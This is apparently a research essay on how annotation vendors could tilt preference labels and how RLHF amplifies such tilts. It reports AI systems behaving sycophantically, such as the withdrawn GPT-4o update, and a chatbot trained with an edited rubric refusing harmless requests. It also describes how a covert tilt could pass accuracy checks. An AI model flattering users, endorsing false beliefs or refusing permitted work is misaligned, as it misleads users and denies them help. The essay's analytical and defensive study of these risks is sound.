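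Franzen and Mader repeated the experiment with 210 students in Bern and five confederates per group. Participants went along with the wrong answer 33% of the time. When each correct answer earned one Swiss franc, the figure fell to 25%. These results suggest that a calibration session could produce some plainly wrong labels, although participants answered correctly about two thirds of the time or more, even against a unanimous group. Annotators usually label alone after a session, so they would face less immediate pressure to repeat an answer they could see was wrong.

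Psychologists distinguish two reasons for conforming. *Prolonged visual perceptual changes induced by short-term dyadic training* (2024) describes informational influence, where people use others' opinions to be more accurate, and normative influence, where they want acceptance or to protect their self-esteem. Asch's participants had little need for information about the lines, whereas Sherif's had almost nothing except other people's judgements to rely on. Informational influence should be more likely to last, because people who think they have learned something have no reason to drop it when the others leave. The 2024 study found prolonged changes in perception after brief training with a single partner, in a design meant to keep group pressure low.

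Paying people for accuracy can reduce or increase conformity, depending on how hard the task is. Franzen and Mader describe a 1996 experiment by Baron and colleagues, in which 90 people tried to identify figures they had seen while two confederates gave wrong answers. A reward for accuracy roughly halved conformity, to 15%, when the task was easy, but increased it when the task was hard, presumably because people who wanted to be right relied more on others. The samples were small and other studies of payment found different results, but the result fits annotation well. A bonus for accurate labels could reduce conformity on clear items while making annotators rely more on the group for ambiguous ones.

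Franzen and Mader also asked five political questions, with the confederates all answering "yes" in some groups and "no" in others. For example, when the confederates answered "yes", 72% of participants agreed that Swiss trade unions should have more power, compared with 29% when the confederates answered "no". The average difference across the five questions was 38 percentage points.

Franzen and Mader compare this 38-point gap with the 33% error rate on the lines, but the gap is between groups pressured in opposite directions. If both pressures were equally strong, each would have moved opinions by about 19 points from what people would have said alone. The effect on political opinions was therefore large, but it doesn't show that people conform more on opinions than on lines. The questions were also fairly general, and participants may not have thought much about them before.

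### Training raters to share a standard

Employers have long trained managers to rate staff consistently. Their preferred method is frame-of-reference training, which gives raters a shared idea of what good and bad performance look like. The trainer defines each quality, describes behaviour that deserves a high or low score, and has trainees rate a practice example. The trainees then compare their ratings, and the trainer explains which score is correct. This is close to what a vendor does in onboarding and calibration.

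An older method taught raters to avoid suspicious patterns, such as giving everyone high scores. Raczynski (2014), in *Comparing the Effectiveness of Self-Paced and Collaborative Frame-of-Reference Training*, describes a 1980 experiment with 72 students that helped to discredit this method. Students trained this way produced fewer of these patterns but rated less accurately than untrained students. Pulakos (1983), in *A Comparison of Two Rater Training Programs*, randomly assigned 108 people to training in accuracy, training in avoiding errors, both or neither. The accuracy training made ratings more accurate, but the error training did not.

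Two meta-analyses, which pool the results of many studies, support frame-of-reference training. Woehr and Huffcutt reviewed 29 studies of rater training in 1994 and, by Raczynski's account, found that the frame-of-reference method had a large positive effect on accuracy. *Rater training revisited* (Roch, Woehr and colleagues, 2012) covered more than four times as many studies and also found that the method improved accuracy, though more on some measures than others.

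Rater training doesn't always work. Maniar, in *The effect of rater training on the reliability and validity*, randomly assigned 47 surgeons to frame-of-reference training or no training before they assessed trainees' suturing and knot-tying. The training had no significant effect on how well the assessment tools performed. This may be because surgeons already have firm views about what makes a good knot. Sherif's participants were similarly harder to influence once they had judged alone.

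"Accuracy" in this research usually means agreement with scores that experts have set. That is reasonable if the experts know what good performance is, but raters learn whatever standard the trainer uses to correct them. If a vendor's answer key gave higher scores to answers that flatter the user, the same training should teach raters that preference, and researchers who measured success against the key would find that the raters had become more accurate. Trainees have no strong reason to doubt the trainer on ambiguous items, so the training should teach a biased standard there about as well as a sound one. They would be more likely to notice that the key was wrong on clear items.

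*Rater training* (2017) tested the parts of the method separately. The training content made raters agree more, but it didn't make them more accurate than a carefully designed control group. Repeated practice did improve accuracy, especially with feedback. So agreement can rise without accuracy improving, even when nobody is trying to tilt the ratings. Feedback also seems to be the most effective part of the training, so whoever gives feedback on the practice items has considerable influence.

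### What discussion adds

Discussion is most useful when one person has noticed something the others missed. Suppose five annotators compare two answers about a child's medicine. Four prefer the friendlier answer, but the fifth sees that its dose is wrong for the child's weight. A majority vote would choose the dangerous answer. In a meeting, the fifth can point to the dosage table, and the others will probably change their labels for a good reason. They may also check doses more carefully afterwards.

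Many disagreements between annotators can't be settled by looking up a fact, such as a dose. In the samples that Zhang and colleagues examined, the length of answers contributed to disagreements more often than mistakes in them did. Annotators can resolve a dispute about length only by adopting someone's preference or finding a rule in the guidelines that they had overlooked.

Discussion can change people's opinions more than written information does. Franzen and Mader describe a 2018 experiment in which 58 people gave their opinion on a local political issue. Of those who then discussed it face to face for 30 to 45 minutes, 38% changed their opinion, compared with 8% of those who instead received written information that contradicted their view. The experiment was small, and we can't tell whether better arguments or social pressure changed people's opinions. It still suggests that a spoken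 ruling could have more effect on annotators than the same ruling added to the guidelines.

One of Sherif's groups shows how hard it can be to tell a well-informed speaker from a merely confident one. In their first session, all three members most often said that the light hadn't moved. Sherif attributed this to the influence of one man, who was president of his college fraternity and manager of the football team. But this man had also held a finger between his eye and the light, and had noticed that the light never crossed it. The light was in fact stationary, so the group had followed him towards the correct answer.

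Before the next session, the experimenter told the group not to move, which ruled out the finger test. The most common estimate rose to four inches for all three and stayed there, even when they later judged alone. A group can benefit from a confident member who has a way of checking the answer, but whoever sets the session's rules can prevent that check. A lead could do this unintentionally by telling annotators not to look anything up.

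Essay marking is a closer parallel to annotation. Raczynski randomly assigned 66 experienced raters to one of two forms of frame-of-reference training before they scored school essays in Georgia. One form used group discussion led by a trainer. In the other, raters worked through similar material at their own pace and met a trainer individually. Everyone then scored the same 50 essays from 1 to 5 on four qualities. A score counted as accurate if it matched the one an expert committee had agreed on.

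Raczynski expected discussion to help, particularly with difficult essays, but the two groups were about equally accurate overall. For organisation, one of the four qualities, discussion may even have made raters less accurate on essays that had divided the experts. Converting the statistical model's estimates into percentages gives the following chances of a typical rater matching the experts' final score:

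| Largest gap between the experts' original scores | Trained at their own pace | Trained in a group |
|---|---|---|
| 0 points | 80% | 83% |
| 1 point | 69% | 66% |
| 2 points | 55% | 44% |

The difference in how steeply accuracy fell was only just statistically significant (p = 0.05), and there was no such difference for ideas or style, so it could be due to chance. It is also unclear what "accurate" means on the last row, because the experts had disagreed by two points before settling on a score. A rater who missed that score may have given a defensible reading that the committee had rejected.

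The overall result is more useful for judging a vendor's influence. If raters learn a standard about as well from prepared material and individual feedback as from a group, a vendor could teach annotators a biased standard without persuasive meetings. A client that sat in on every calibration session could still miss what annotators were learning from their practice items.

### From the laboratory to a remote workforce

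Most of the classic experiments put students in a room with strangers for a few hours. Annotators often work at home for weeks or months and may know their colleagues only as names in a chat channel. Someone who can turn off their camera or ignore the channel should feel less of the embarrassment that Asch's participants probably felt. Some annotators argue over their differences in consensus meetings, as at GlobalLogic, a contractor for Google, but others only read the outcome.

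People can be influenced by others' answers without meeting face to face. Franzen and Mader describe a 1955 study by Crutchfield in which people answered anonymously. When they thought others agreed, 58% agreed that a society may suspend free speech when it feels threatened, compared with 19% of people who answered alone. In a more recent online experiment, 391 workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk answered trivia questions while seeing the most popular answer to each. Paying them for correct answers made them choose the popular answer more often. This was often sensible, since popular answers to trivia questions tend to be right. An annotator could reasonably treat colleagues' labels the same way.

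Remote training can work well too. Raczynski cites a 2010 study in which essay raters who trained online, some of them away from the scoring centre, were more accurate than raters who trained in a group at the centre. The researchers didn't assign raters to the groups at random, so the online raters may have been better to begin with.

Authority and pay probably make annotators easier to influence than the students were. Asch's confederates were apparently other students, and they gave no reasons for their answers. A team lead can explain a ruling, say that it reflects what the client wants, and have work returned if it doesn't comply. Sherif's participants lost nothing by disagreeing with their partner, but an annotator who keeps disagreeing may lose the job.

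Remote work may also spread the influence less evenly. People who attend every call will learn a ruling sooner than those who skim the chat, and annotators in different time zones may learn different versions from different leads. The ruling could then strongly skew one team's labels and barely affect another's, at least until reviewers start returning work that doesn't follow it.

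## What happens to a tilt when a model is trained on the labels?

A shared tilt can grow during training. In an idealised calculation, if annotators favour one kind of answer 90% of the time, a chatbot trained on their labels could end up giving that kind of answer almost every time. The effects in experiments have mostly been smaller, and those experiments used existing preference data or AI judges, not annotators whom a vendor had taught a slanted interpretation of the guidelines.

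### From votes to a reward gap

Reward models commonly rely on the Bradley-Terry model, a formula from 1952 for turning the results of paired comparisons into scores. Each answer gets a reward *r*, and the chance that annotators prefer answer A to answer B depends only on the difference between the two rewards:

P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + e^(−(r_A − r_B)))

Engineers know how often annotators chose each answer and want the rewards, so they need the formula the other way round:

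r_A − r_B = ln(P(A beats B) / P(B beats A))

In the earlier example of 1,000 comparisons, annotators split evenly on ambiguous items until the vendor's lead issued a ruling. An even split gives a reward gap of ln 1, or zero. After the ruling, annotators picked the favoured answer 90% of the time, which raised the gap to ln 9, or about 2.2. A 60% to 40% split would give a gap of ln 1.5, or about 0.41.

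A client can unintentionally widen the gap by training only on majority votes. In that example, a majority of five annotators picked the favoured answer 99.1% of the time, so the gap would more than double, to about 4.7.

### From a reward gap to the chatbot's answers

In the second stage of training, the chatbot learns to give answers that earn higher rewards. Engineers usually also penalise it for moving too far from its starting behaviour, because a chatbot that pursues reward alone can drift into incoherent text. The ideal balance between the two aims has a simple form:

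new probability of an answer ∝ starting probability × e^(b × reward)

The sign ∝ means "proportional to", and the values still have to be scaled so that the probabilities add up to 1. The number *b* measures how hard training pushes for reward. Researchers write *b* in different ways, and some use its inverse.

Suppose the chatbot starts out equally likely to give a flattering answer or a blunt one, and the two are otherwise equally good. Training multiplies the odds of the flattering answer by e^(b × gap), which is 9^b after the 90% ruling. The table shows how often the trained chatbot would flatter the user.

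| Annotators' split | Reward gap | b = 0.5 | b = 1 | b = 2 | b = 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90/10 | 2.20 | 75.0% | 90.0% | 98.8% | over 99.9% |
| 70/30 | 0.85 | 60.4% | 70.0% | 84.5% | 98.6% |
| 60/40 | 0.41 | 55.1% | 60.0% | 69.2% | 88.4% |
| 53/47 | 0.12 | 51.5% | 53.0% | 56.0% | 64.6% |

At *b* = 1, the chatbot reproduces the annotators' split. Below 1 it understates their lean, and above 1 it exaggerates it. The last row uses an example from Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk. They point out that a gap of 0.12 hardly matters for one pair of answers but gives a consistent advantage if it recurs across a whole class of prompts.

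These figures assume that the reward model fits the annotators' votes exactly, that the answers differ only in the favoured trait, and that training reaches the ideal balance. None of these holds exactly in real training. OpenAI's *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* reports a test in which the chatbot was still well below the best achievable reward after two million practice answers. The paper's summarisation models used penalties equivalent to a *b* of 10 for news articles and about 33 for Reddit posts. But the effect of *b* depends on the scale of the rewards, so we can't simply look up those values in the table.

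The effect also depends on the chatbot's starting behaviour. If the chatbot flatters users 10% of the time at first, the 90% ruling raises that rate to 50% at *b* = 1 and 90% at *b* = 2. If the rate starts at 0.1%, it rises to only 0.9% and 7.5%. A tilt therefore has the most effect on questions where the chatbot already gives both kinds of answer, and those will often be the ambiguous ones.

Some developers use a reward model without retraining the chatbot. They generate several answers to a prompt and keep the one with the highest reward, a method called best-of-N. The size of the reward gap matters less here because only the ranking counts. If each answer has a 50% chance of being flattering and the answers are otherwise equal, four attempts will include at least one flattering answer 94% of the time, and a flattering answer will get the highest reward whether the gap is 2.2 or 0.12. Real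 answers also differ in other qualities, and those differences would often outweigh the smaller gap.

### When training amplifies agreement

A real chatbot can give thousands of answers to the same prompt, some of them flattering and excellent, others flattering and poor. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, work out what happens in this more general case. They study prompts in which the user has a false belief. Let *A* be 1 if an answer endorses the belief and 0 if it doesn't. Then, under ideal training:

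change in the share of endorsing answers = Cov(A, e^(b × r)) / Z

*Z* is the average of e^(b × r) over the starting chatbot's answers. Cov is covariance, which is positive when two quantities tend to be high together. Training therefore makes the chatbot more sycophantic exactly when endorsing answers are overrepresented among its high-reward answers. The same equation holds for any other trait, such as caution or a political lean.

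When training optimizes only weakly for reward, sycophancy rises if endorsing answers have a higher average reward than correcting ones. With stronger training, a few exceptional answers can reverse the result. For example, suppose every endorsing answer has a reward of 1, while 90% of correcting answers have a reward of 0 and the other 10% have a reward of 5. Endorsing answers have the higher average (1 against 0.5), so weak training (*b* = 0.1) raises their share from 50% to 51%. Stronger training (*b* = 1) favors the few high-reward corrections so heavily that the share of endorsing answers falls to about 15%.

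Shapira and colleagues trace the average reward gap back to the annotators with a bias statistic:

B = average of ln(P(endorsing answer wins) / P(correcting answer wins))

The average covers every pairing of an endorsing answer with a correcting answer to the same prompt. If the Bradley-Terry formula describes the annotators' choices accurately, *B* equals the average reward gap. If the formula is only approximate, we can be sure that the reward model favours endorsement only if *B* exceeds the likely error.

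*B* can be negative even if annotators usually choose the endorsing answer. Suppose they choose it 60% of the time in nine pairings out of ten but only 1% of the time in the tenth. They choose it 54% of the time overall, but *B* is about −0.09 because the tenth pairing is so lopsided. A client estimating the effect of a ruling would therefore need to know both how often annotators choose flattery overall and how strongly they reject the worst of it.

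Shapira and colleagues tested the later part of this chain in experiments. They took factual questions and added a user's mistaken belief, such as "I think the answer is X but I'm really not sure". They call this "bias injection", but it changes the prompt, not the annotators' labels. For each prompt, they generated 64 answers that endorsed the mistake and 64 that corrected it, then scored them with public reward models trained on human preferences.

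Endorsing answers had the higher average reward on roughly 30% to 40% of prompts, and the share was similar for three reward models of very different sizes. The researchers also applied best-of-N to answers from a separate chatbot. As the number of attempts grew, the chatbot's answers became more sycophantic on prompts where the reward model had favoured endorsement and less sycophantic on the others. The chatbot was also more sycophantic after reinforcement learning than before.

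This is good evidence that a reward gap predicts which way a chatbot's behaviour will move. The 30% to 40% figure is less certain. The researchers produced the two sets of answers by giving the chatbot different instructions, so the endorsing answers may also have sounded more encouraging or confident, and the reward models may have scored that style higher. The experiments also didn't vary the labels, so they don't show how large a reward gap a particular ruling would create.

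Shapira and colleagues propose to subtract a penalty from the reward of answers that endorse a false belief. The penalty is just large enough to stop training from making the chatbot more sycophantic than it was at the start:

penalty = (1/b) × ln(average e^(b × r) of endorsing answers / average e^(b × r) of correcting answers)

If the result is negative, the penalty is zero. In the example with two answers and a 90% ruling, the penalty is 2.2, which cancels the reward gap. They prove that this penalty changes the trained chatbot as little as possible, but they didn't train a chatbot with it. They cite a 2024 experiment by Papadatos and Freedman in which a cruder penalty for agreement reduced sycophancy under best-of-N. To use the penalty, a client would have to know that endorsement was the problem and have a reliable way to detect it, so the penalty can't correct a tilt that nobody has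 noticed.

### A model that learned to copy

A habit shared by annotators can accidentally come to dominate a model's behaviour, as happened in OpenAI's 2019 project. The researchers wanted a model that summarised texts in its own words, but after training on 60,000 human labels, it mostly copied. It took 71% of the sentences in its summaries of Reddit posts directly from the source, and 98% of those in its summaries of news articles.

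The instructions told annotators to penalise inaccuracy and repetition, but not copying. Copied sentences are usually accurate, so the annotators had a sensible reason to reward copying. The researchers found no false statements in 26 of 30 of the model's Reddit summaries and 29 of 30 of its news summaries, compared with 8 and 19 for a model trained on human-written summaries.

Accuracy doesn't fully explain why annotators preferred copying, though. They preferred the copying model's summaries to human-written ones 96% of the time for Reddit posts and 84% for news. They also preferred the first three sentences of the source to the human summary 89% of the time. The researchers suspected that some annotators mainly checked for copying because it was quick, and said they had failed to detect this during the project. *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* describes the result as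 a mismatch between the quality the researchers wanted and the quality annotators judged.

The annotators faced the same gap in the instructions and the same incentive to work fast, and the model learned the shortcut they took. This didn't require anyone to issue a ruling, but the labels could have looked much the same if a vendor's lead had told annotators to favour copied sentences.

The project also suggests that a model can learn a simple trait from fairly few labels. In another task, annotators chose the most positive and happy continuation of a story. After 5,000 labels, they preferred the trained model's continuations to the original model's 88% of the time, and using 20,000 labels made little difference. But all of these labels concerned one trait, whereas on a general project the labels that carry a tilt would be scattered among many others.

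### Models trained on labels from an edited rubric

Ding and colleagues ran the closest test of steering from start to finish. They deliberately edited an AI judge's rubric so that the judge became less accurate on some data but not on a benchmark. They had the judge label training data once with the original rubric and once with the edited one, and trained a separate copy of a chatbot on each set of labels. They used direct preference optimisation, which trains the chatbot on the labelled comparisons without a separate reward model.

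Another AI model then compared the two chatbots' answers. If the edit had made no difference, each chatbot would have won about half the time. The figures show how often the chatbot trained with the edited rubric won, for versions based on the open model Llama 3 8B.

| Training data | Test data | Helpfulness | Harmlessness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Other data | Other data | 40.2% | 41.7% |
| Benchmark | Benchmark | 43.1% | 33.7% |
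| Both | Other data | 43.0% | 34.1% |
| Both | Benchmark | 39.7% | 23.9% |

The chatbot trained with the edited rubric did worse in every case. On the other data, it won about 40% of comparisons, and separate reward models gave a similar result. It was often no better than it had been before this training.

The benchmark results are more surprising, because the judge was about as accurate there with the edited rubric as before. But accuracy can stay the same when a judge corrects some old mistakes and makes an equal number of new ones. If the new mistakes all favour the same kind of answer, the chatbot can learn that preference. A client that checks a vendor's labels only by overall accuracy could miss a tilt for the same reason.

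The experiment has two limits as a model of vendor steering. The labels came from an AI judge, which applies a rubric more uniformly than human annotators apply a ruling. The researchers also searched for the most damaging edits, whereas a vendor's lead would probably issue a few plausible rulings and never measure their effect.

### Sycophancy

Researchers have studied sycophancy more than the other two tilts, partly because ordinary preference data may already encourage it. In *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023) examined 15,000 pairs of answers from Anthropic's helpfulness data. They had GPT-4 compare the answers in each pair on 23 features, such as truthfulness and empathy, and estimated how much each feature affected annotators' choices. Annotators favoured truthful answers, but they also favoured answers that matched the user's beliefs,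 and this was consistently among the most predictive features. No single feature changed the chance of an answer being preferred by more than about six percentage points.

The reward model behind Anthropic's Claude 2 had learned some of this preference. When a user stated a misconception, it scored a persuasive answer that agreed with the user above a bare correction 95% of the time. It usually gave a higher score to a correction that explained the mistake, but on the hardest misconceptions it scored the agreeing answer higher 45% of the time.

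Optimising against this reward model had mixed effects. During reinforcement learning, Claude 2 became more likely to tailor its feedback to users' tastes and to repeat their mistakes, but best-of-N sampling made it less likely to repeat them. Sharma and colleagues also found sycophancy before reinforcement learning began, so preference data wasn't the only cause.

A larger analysis three years later, *From Preference Data to Personalization* (Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues, 2026), suggests that annotators' natural taste for agreement is fairly weak. It compared answers in three datasets by how far they agreed with the user. In Anthropic's data, annotators preferred the more agreeable answer in 35.5% of pairs and the less agreeable one in 24.9%, and the rest were ties. Excluding ties, they chose the more agreeable answer 59% of the time. The figure was also 59% in Chatbot Arena, a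 public site where users vote on answers, but 52% in Community Alignment, a dataset from annotators in five countries.

Much of this preference was harmless, because the user was right. The datasets differed most where agreement was a mistake. When a user made an invalid moral or interpersonal claim, the more agreeable answer had an advantage of 23.4 percentage points in Chatbot Arena but a disadvantage of 2.3 points in Community Alignment. Vendors influence who the annotators are and what the project asks them to judge, and Bhattacharjee and colleagues suggest that the difference depends partly on these two factors.

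Their figures also help show how large a ruling's effect could be. A 59% preference corresponds to a reward gap of about 0.36, close to the 60/40 row in the earlier table. A ruling that annotators followed 90% of the time would create a gap about six times as large on the items it covered. This comparison is rough because the answers in these datasets also differed in other ways.

On 28 April 2025, OpenAI began withdrawing an update to GPT-4o, then the model behind ChatGPT, because it had made the model too sycophantic. The company had finished releasing the update three days earlier. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the updated model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged impulsive actions.

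The GPT‑4o update added a new reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes that this and other changes together weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. Each change had looked beneficial on its own. *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI's first statement, said the company had focused too much on short-term feedback.

OpenAI's automated tests looked good before the release, and the small group of users who tried the new version seemed to like it. Some expert testers said the model's behaviour felt slightly off, but OpenAI had no test specifically for sycophancy and released the update anyway.

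The feedback came from users rather than paid annotators, and nobody was trying to steer the model. Even so, the case shows that a modest lean towards agreeable answers can noticeably change a model used by millions of people, and that a leading developer can miss the change until after release. A model trained on labels that a vendor had tilted towards agreement would have gone through the same tests.

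### Politics

A political tilt is harder to trace to annotators, because reward models can lean politically without any political labels. *On the Relationship between Truth and Political Bias in Language Models* (Fulay, Brannon and colleagues, 2024) tested three public reward models on 13,855 pairs of left-leaning and right-leaning statements on the same topics, and all three gave the left-leaning statements higher rewards on average.

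Annotators' preferences were an obvious possible cause of the left lean, so Fulay and colleagues trained new reward models only to tell true statements from false ones. They used four datasets of facts and models of three sizes, and removed the little political content they found. In eleven of the twelve combinations, the models still favoured left-leaning statements, and larger models usually leaned further left. Differences in writing style didn't seem to explain most of the effect, and the researchers left its cause open.

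A client that finds its reward model leans left therefore can't conclude that its vendor's annotators caused the lean. To find the cause, it would need to compare reward models trained from the same starting model on labels from different sources. The client could easily mistake a deliberate tilt to the left for this existing lean, while a tilt to the right might partly cancel the lean and make the reward model look more neutral.

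The public reward models' lean also varied by topic. They favoured the left-leaning side most clearly on climate change, but the right-leaning side on taxes. A reward model can therefore favour different sides on different issues, as it would have to if it learned the invented rulings on rent control and immigration. An average score across all topics could hide much of this pattern.

The small number of political comparisons may limit how much a vendor could tilt a model. If opinionated prompts were as common as they were in InstructGPT's data, 60,000 comparisons would include about 4,600 on opinions, political or not. This is close to the 5,000 labels OpenAI used in 2019 to train a model to write cheerful stories, but a political lean spread over many issues is probably harder to learn than a cheerful tone.

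### Caution and other values

One edited rubric in Ding and colleagues' study treated not engaging with a request as the safest choice. The chatbot trained on the resulting labels began to refuse harmless requests or answer them very briefly. The chatbot trained with the original rubric gave more responsive answers that were no riskier, and the independent AI judge preferred them. This is a single illustrative case, but it closely resembles the invented ruling that sends users to an electrician.

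Another edited rubric favoured brevity. Under the original, the judge preferred a fuller answer to a technical question, even though the user had asked for a short one. After the edit, the judge chose a minimal, less informative answer. The chatbot trained on the new labels gave one-word answers where a brief explanation would have been more useful.

Bhattacharjee and colleagues tested whether admirable values can lead to sycophancy. They chose 20 values, including supportiveness, empathy and social harmony, and had an AI model write rubrics for them. Their request didn't mention sycophancy, but some of the rubrics encouraged it. The rubric for social harmony included an instruction for the judge to reward answers that "avoid contentious corrections even when the user is factually wrong".

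For each value, the researchers trained one copy of a small Llama model with a rubric that emphasised the value and another with a rubric that emphasised its opposite. They then counted how often each copy agreed with users when it should have corrected or questioned them.

| Training steps | Extra inappropriate agreement when the rubric emphasised the value |
|---|---|
| 10 | 0.34 percentage points |
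| 250 | 1.07 percentage points |
| 500 | 1.66 percentage points |
| 1,000 | 2.95 percentage points |

After 1,000 steps, the models trained to emphasise a value agreed inappropriately 39.9% of the time, compared with 36.9% for those trained on its opposite. The difference was in the same direction for all 20 values and was largest for supportiveness, at 6 points. The gap was still growing when training stopped, as we would expect if further optimisation amplifies a tilt.

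The effect is small compared with the idealised calculation, even though the researchers chose values that seemed likely to increase sycophancy. When they picked 20 values at random, some increased sycophancy and others reduced it, so an ordinary client that emphasises a value has no particular reason to expect more of it. But someone who wanted more sycophancy could choose a value that increases it, and the resulting rubric might look respectable.

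### Whether a tilt spreads to clear cases

A ruling on ambiguous items would do more harm if it also changed the chatbot's behaviour on clear ones. This is possible because a reward model applies the patterns it has learned to every kind of item.

Suppose annotators choose an accurate answer over a flattering but inaccurate one 95% of the time, which gives a reward gap of 2.9. If training on the ambiguous items led the reward model to add 2.2 to the reward for every flattering answer, the gap would shrink to about 0.75. At *b* = 1, a chatbot that started out equally likely to give either answer would then give the accurate one only 68% of the time instead of 95%.

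The clear items in the training data should limit this. Whenever annotators reject a flattering answer because it is wrong, the reward model gets evidence that flattery isn't always good. But this works only if the data contain enough such pairs, because clear items that involve something else, such as a coding error, provide little evidence about when to reject flattery. Bhattacharjee and colleagues raise a similar concern about data in which users are mostly right, where a model could learn to agree in general even if every label is correct.

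They didn't train a model to check whether a tilt in the labels on ambiguous items spreads to clear ones, and their experiment with values can't settle it either. The models did become more agreeable on test messages unlike their training prompts, so the tilt carried over to new material. But some of the rubrics rewarded agreement even with plain factual errors, so the tilt was never limited to ambiguous cases. A direct test would apply a ruling only to ambiguous items, leave the labels on clear items unchanged, and evaluate the trained chatbot on both.

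### How other training dilutes a tilt

Developers rarely train a chatbot on one vendor's labels alone. Suppose half the labels on a type of ambiguous item come from annotators who follow the 90% ruling and half from annotators who split evenly. The combined split is 70/30, and the reward gap falls from 2.2 to 0.85. At *b* = 1, the chatbot would give the favoured answer 70% of the time instead of 90%. Stronger training would raise that share to 84% at *b* = 2 and back to 90% at about *b* = 2.6.

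The chatbot's earlier training also matters. When OpenAI's researchers trained a summarisation model on annotators' preferences, it copied whole sentences 71% of the time for Reddit posts and 98% for news. When they trained it on human-written summaries first, those rates were 6% and 30%. The annotators' habits were the same, but the model had started from a different way of writing. The annotators still preferred the version that copied more, so further rounds of training might have brought some of the copying back.

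Other rewards can limit the effect of a tilt too, as OpenAI believes its main reward signal did before the April 2025 update. If engineers change the balance between the rewards, a tilt that had no visible effect in one version of a chatbot could appear in the next, even if the change had nothing to do with the vendor's labels.

In the mixed training in Ding and colleagues' experiment, the judge had labelled the added benchmark data with the edited rubric too, so the researchers were adding more tilted labels. Adding them didn't reliably help and made the results on harmlessness worse, but this doesn't show that diluting a tilt with clean labels fails. The researchers also combined the two sets in a single round of training. A client that trains on a vendor's labels first and on its own afterwards may get a different result, depending on how much the chatbot retains from the first round.

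## Has this happened, and how does it differ from ordinary interpretation?

As of December 2026, nobody has publicly shown that an annotation vendor secretly steered its workforce. The latest reporting concerns other problems. In September, Cox described contractors who lost their jobs for using AI to do their work for OpenAI, but they were individuals breaking the rules. Cox's report on Project Lily dealt mainly with the privacy of ChatGPT users.

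This is only weak evidence that steering doesn't happen, because a vendor that steered labels effectively would have honest annotators, high agreement among them and few written instructions to leak. Still, journalists have obtained training documents from several large projects, and none of the documents they describe shows a vendor pursuing a political agenda of its own. The nearest known cases have some features of steering but lack others.

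### xAI's worked examples

The most openly political case involves a client and its own staff. xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, trains its chatbot Grok with annotators it calls tutors. In February 2025, Business Insider's *Inside Grok's war on 'woke'* reported, based on internal training documents and interviews with seven current and former employees, that new tutors had to read a document with ten principles for rating Grok's answers. The principles included "be unbiased" and "do not moralize, preach, or judge". The document also included instructions to look out for "woke ideology" and "cancel culture".

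The document also contained sample answers, some labelled as shining examples and others as violations of xAI's principles. Four of the published examples show what xAI wanted:

- An answer about the US "border crisis" should include more context on public criticism of the government's efforts.
- Asked whether racism can affect white people, Grok should give "a hard yes". An answer about the effects of racism on marginalised groups was a violation.
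- Asked whether misgendering people or a nuclear war would do more harm, Grok should explain that misgendering can be hurtful but that the scale of harm is very different.
- An answer about Disney's "diversity quota" that mentioned the benefits of meaningful representation was a violation.

Some of these verdicts are easy to defend. Nuclear war obviously does more harm than misgendering. xAI objected to the Disney answer partly because Grok discussed characters and storytelling when asked about the workforce, and denied having opinions while giving one. An annotator of any political persuasion could mark an answer down for those faults. But all four examples correct Grok in a direction conservatives would tend to welcome. Studying them would give a tutor a fairly good idea of which bias to look for, which the instruction to "be unbiased" would not do on its own.

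Business Insider published only some of the examples, and its selection could exaggerate their political lean. The workers it interviewed disagreed about the training. Four felt that it heavily favoured right-wing beliefs, and one worker thought it was designed to filter out left-leaning tutors, in which case it would select tutors by their politics as well as change how they label. Another, who had worked elsewhere in the industry, called it "very normal work". xAI didn't respond to requests for comment, and nobody has published the labels, so we can't tell how much the examples changed them.

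Two other xAI projects raise similar questions. In one, on image generation, tutors compared eight images per prompt and chose at least two. Four of the ten images in their training examples were explicitly political, including kittens beside a Trump 2024 sign and the investor George Soros in hell. xAI told tutors that the images they reviewed were based on users' requests. In the other project, on "political neutrality", tutors had to challenge Grok on subjects such as feminism, socialism and gender identity. Again, the project's name didn't indicate which way to correct an answer, but the choice of subjects might have.

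Snoswell's *How do you stop an AI model from turning Nazi?* points to another pair of xAI's instructions. Grok shouldn't "impose an opinion that confirms or denies a user's bias", but it also shouldn't claim that both sides have merit when they don't. Both instructions are sensible, and somebody has to decide which one applies to each debate. In the invented rulings on rent control and immigration, the lead made the same kind of decision.

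xAI wasn't steering in the sense used here, because the client itself chose the direction. Musk had also publicly promoted Grok as an alternative to "woke" chatbots. The case does show that a trainer can place a neutral principle beside examples that mostly correct one side. A vendor could do the same without its client's knowledge.

Two later incidents at xAI involved changes that the company disowned. *Why does Grok post false, offensive things on X?* (Czopek, 2025) describes how an employee changed Grok's system prompt, the instructions a chatbot receives before a conversation. The new prompt told Grok to ignore sources that accused Musk or Donald Trump of spreading misinformation. An xAI engineer said the employee had thought the change would help, and that the company reversed it once users pointed it out. Three months later, Grok began mentioning "white genocide" in South Africa in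 replies about baseball and other unrelated subjects. xAI blamed an "unauthorized modification" of the prompt.

xAI said that people inside the company had acted without permission, which is closer to steering than the tutors' training was. But they changed a prompt rather than labels, so users could see the results almost immediately and xAI could restore the old wording. A client that discovered its preference data was skewed might have to find the affected labels among many thousands and retrain the model.

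### Surge AI's list of approved websites

The clearest example of a vendor giving instructions that its client says it hadn't seen is a spreadsheet from Surge AI. It listed websites that annotators could use, and others they had to avoid, while helping to train Anthropic's models. *Here's the List of Websites Gig Workers Used to Fine-Tune Anthropic's AI* (Price, 2025) reproduces part of a Business Insider report on the spreadsheet.

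Tom's Guide's *Claude AI training leak reveals trusted and banned websites* reports more than 120 approved sites and more than 50 banned ones. The approved sites included Harvard, Bloomberg and the Mayo Clinic, while Stanford, Reddit, the New York Times and the Wall Street Journal were banned.

Anthropic said it hadn't known about the list. According to the longer extract in beSpacific's *Here’s the list of websites gig workers used to fine-tune Anthropic’s AI*, a spokesperson said a vendor created the document "without our involvement" and that Anthropic couldn't validate its contents. Surge declined to comment on who created it, but said it took data security seriously and was looking into the matter.

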